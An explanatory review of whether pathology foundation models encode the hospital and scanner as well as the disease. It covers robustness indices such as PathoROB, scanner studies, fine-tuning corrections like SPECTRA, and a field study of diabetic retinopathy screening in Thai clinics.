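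Three training methods designed to handle differences between training data and the data met in use mostly failed to beat ordinary training. At a new hospital, they scored 59.5% to 68.4%, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training. Pre-training later helped more. WiSE-FT, which averages CLIP's weights from before and after fine-tuning, outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on satellite images and wildlife photographs. Developers of models for tissue slides now usually start from networks pre-trained on tissue images.

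### Do pathology models represent the disease or the hospital?

To examine a tumour, a laboratory cuts a thin section of tissue, stains it and scans it. Software divides the scan into small tiles. A pathology foundation model, which is a network pre-trained on many such tiles, then turns each tile into a vector. Developers usually keep the network's weights fixed and train a small classifier on the vectors. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, so the vectors can contain information about the hospital as well as the disease.

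de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, compared ten such networks on 2,000 tiles covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each tile they found the 50 tiles with the most similar vectors and calculated

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 0.74. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's vectors identified the medical centre 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83.0% of the time. This comparison somewhat favours the centre, because a stain colours every tile, while some tiles contain too little tissue structure to reveal the cancer type.

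The team also linked mistakes to the centre each tile came from. They classified each tile by its most similar neighbours, then checked where the neighbours responsible for wrong answers came from. If the centre had no effect, one in five of these neighbours would share the tile's centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

A later benchmark, PathoROB, uses a different index. It counts only neighbours that match the tile in one respect:

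RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same disease class from other centres, and OS is the number with another class from the same centre. Suppose that of 100 neighbours, 50 share both class and centre, 25 share only the class, 15 share only the centre and 10 share neither. The older index is 75/65, or 1.15, and the newer one is 25/40, or 0.63. The 50 neighbours that share both move the older index towards 1 without showing which factor matters more. On the newer index, 0.5 means that class and centre matter equally.

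The Berlin research institute BIFOLD, which helped develop PathoROB, describes tests of 20 models on around 100,000 tiles from 34 centres. The hospital a tile came from could be predicted from the models' vectors with 88% to 98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that PathoROB's robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and that models with more training data tended to score higher. So most models' vectors reflected biology more strongly than the centre, but all of them contained some information about the centre.

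Information about the hospital does little harm if the final classifier does not use it. The danger is greatest when hospitals are linked to diagnoses in the training data, for example when one hospital supplies mostly cancerous tissue. BIFOLD describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital the model had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

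### What a different scanner does to a diagnosis

In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) isolated the scanner's effect by scanning the same 384 breast cancer slides on five machines. They built classifiers on 14 pre-trained networks, trained them on a public collection and tested them on the new scans. AUROC was largely similar across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted.

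This can happen because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the patients. Suppose the model gives two patients probabilities of 60% and 45% of having a high-grade tumour when it uses images from one scanner, and 48% and 35% when it uses images from another. The ranking is the same, but with a threshold of 50%, the model classifies the first patient's tumour as high-grade only on the first scanner.

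The team used a multi-rater version of κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, to compare the decisions from the five scans. κ ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the network and the task. Scans from two scanners of the same model gave nearly matching vectors, which suggests that replacing a broken scanner with an identical one is fairly safe.

Changing the laboratory as well as the scanner can move patients between risk groups. In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict survival in colorectal cancer and tested them on 2,875 patients. Each patient had one section stained and scanned in Britain and another stained in Norway and scanned on five machines. With features from six of the eight pre-trained networks, the models put two images of the same patient in the same risk group in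 85% to 91% of comparisons. The figure was about 82% with Phikon-v2 and about 75% with Hibou-L. Most of this disagreement can't come from real differences between sections, because 10 of each patient's 15 image pairs show the same section scanned on different machines.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven networks on 14 kinds of soft tissue tumour and found that even the best lost 6% to 10% of their accuracy on slides stained at several other institutions. Adding a few such slides to the classifier's training data removed much of the loss.

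The effect also depends on the task and the type of image. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) found that the average F1 for detecting dividing cells in breast tumours was 0.683 on the training scanner and 0.325 on another. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found that a change of scanner hurt performance most in MRI, moderately in X-rays and very little in CT.

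### Correcting the models

Developers can correct for differences between scanners by changing the images, the final classifier or the pre-trained network. Standardising image colours and adjusting the feature vectors for each centre help, but PANDA-PLUS-Bench reports that even combining them did not remove the loss in performance across centres.

Henriksen and colleagues changed only the classifier. During training they used pairs of scans of the same section and added two penalties to the usual loss:

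L = L_task + w₁ · L_tile + w₂ · L_score

L_tile is small when a piece of tissue has similar vectors on both scanners and tissue from different patients has different vectors. L_score is the squared difference between the final predictions for the two scans. For six of the eight networks, the risk groups now matched in more than 93% of comparisons, and survival predictions improved for every network except Virchow2.

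In a second task, predicting whether an early tumour had spread to the lymph nodes, agreement with Virchow2 rose from 80% to 97% and AUROC from 0.63 to 0.73. L_score accounted for most of the gain in consistency. Very large penalties lowered accuracy, as might be expected, since a model that gives every patient the same score is perfectly consistent but can't tell patients apart. The best penalty weight varied from 7.5 to 150 between networks and tasks, so a hospital would need labelled data to choose it.

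Changing the pre-trained network itself would spare every user from repeating this work. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) introduces SPECTRA, which does this with small LoRA updates. Its training data show the same tissue samples under ten staining protocols and five scanners. Each training step takes 900 places in the tissue under two combinations of stain and scanner. For a tile i under the first combination, the network must find its partner among all 900 tiles under the second. Apart from some extra weights, the loss is

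−log [exp(s_ii/0.07) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/0.07)]

where s_ij is the similarity between tile i under the first combination and tile j under the second. All 900 candidates share one stain and one scanner, so the network can't use either to find the match.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026), from the company Waiv, also reports fine-tuning ten networks to resist such differences. The table gives PathoROB's index before and after each method.

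| Network | Before | Filiot and colleagues | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Both methods brought most networks to about 0.9, wherever they started. The gains on medical tasks were much smaller. Filiot and colleagues' models raised their average score on tasks such as predicting mutations and survival from 54.9 to 56.6. The 43% improvement in overall performance that the team reports is based on the models' ranks on three benchmarks. According to the SPECTRA paper, the team had not described its method as of September 2026, so outsiders can't reproduce it.

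SPECTRA's code is public. Its developers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, which somewhat inflates the measured gain on that test. Calibration got worse for four of the seven networks. None of the tests measured whether doctors made better diagnoses.

Developers can also pre-train on more varied scans. *HERO* (2026) describes a network pre-trained on about 575,000 slides from three scanner platforms. The network had the highest PathoROB index in the paper's comparison, despite using far less data than the next-best models.

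### Eye screening in Thailand

The pathology studies used stored slides, so they don't show what happens when a program advises staff while a patient waits. Screening for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, provides an early example. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) validated a program on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them clear enough to grade, whereas a clinic also has to deal with unclear ones.

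Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. They found that social and environmental conditions affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work, which accuracy tests on stored, gradable images would not have shown.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed patients at Thai clinics from December 2018 to March 2020. Among the 7,651 patients analyzed, the deep-learning program was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. The clinics referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), some because of disease or poor eyesight and others because the program couldn't grade their photographs. A referral for an unclear photograph uses a specialist's time even if the eye is healthy, and better photographs could save some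 of that time.

The accuracy figure describes only the program, but patients' care also depended on retina specialists, who checked every image as a safeguard.

### What field studies cannot separate

The designs differ in how many causes they can rule out.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer slides on five scanners | Patient, section and stain | Scanner |
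| British and Norwegian colorectal slides | Patient and tumour | Section, thickness, stain and scanner |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital in WILDS | Task | Patients, stain and scanner |
| Eye screening in clinics compared with stored images | Disease | Patients, photographs, staff and workflow |

Hospitals can also use different thresholds for calling a tumour malignant, so a model can lose accuracy at a new hospital even when it has missed nothing in the tissue. The Thai study reduced this kind of inconsistency by having retina specialists agree on the reference answers.

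Even after a careful correction, the cause of a change in scores can be unclear. After SPECTRA's training, scores on one set of tissue images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5 points on average. In this collection, each code for the source of a sample corresponds to one institution and one type of cancer, so a model can guess the cancer by recognising the source. Scores may have fallen because SPECTRA removed this misleading clue, or because it removed useful biological information. A test on the same cancers at hospitals outside the collection would help to show which explanation is right.

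### Did laboratory rankings hold up?

Models ranked similarly on tests of the same kind. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models on three benchmarks and found nearly the same order each time, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. Weak models were also easy to identify. Phikon-v2 had the lowest PathoROB index of the ten networks that Filiot and colleagues started with, and it also did badly in the scanner and colorectal studies.

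The ranking of the better models was less stable. Virchow2 was the most robust model in the study by de Jong and colleagues, but it was among the weakest on most of Thiringer and colleagues' measures of how vectors differ across scanners. The two studies tested different properties, and a network can separate tumours from healthy tissue even if every slide's vector moves a long way when the scanner changes. CONCH, which learned from images and captions, was among the most robust to scanner changes but not among the best at the medical tasks.

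In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) applied eleven simulated disturbances to twelve pathology models and found that mid-sized ones such as UNI2 and Virchow2 were at least as resilient as larger ones. On real scanners, however, UNI2-h's vectors shifted more than almost any other network's. These results don't directly contradict each other, since the first study summarised accuracy and the scanner study measured how far the vectors shifted, but a good score under simulated disturbances can't replace a test on the actual scanner.

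A network's performance also depends on the task. Henriksen and colleagues found that Hibou-L was the least accurate and least consistent network for predicting survival, but the most accurate for predicting spread to the lymph nodes.

Measuring how different two sets of images look does not replace measuring a model's performance on them either. Aubreville estimated the distance between scanners using a measure related to the term D in Ben-David and colleagues' error bound, but the estimates did not reflect the loss in performance.

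A hospital that plans to change scanners can get more relevant evidence by scanning a sample of its own slides on both machines and counting how often the model's decision changes. Like corruption tests that count changed answers, this comparison needs no labels, but a pathologist would still have to check some slides where the decisions agree.
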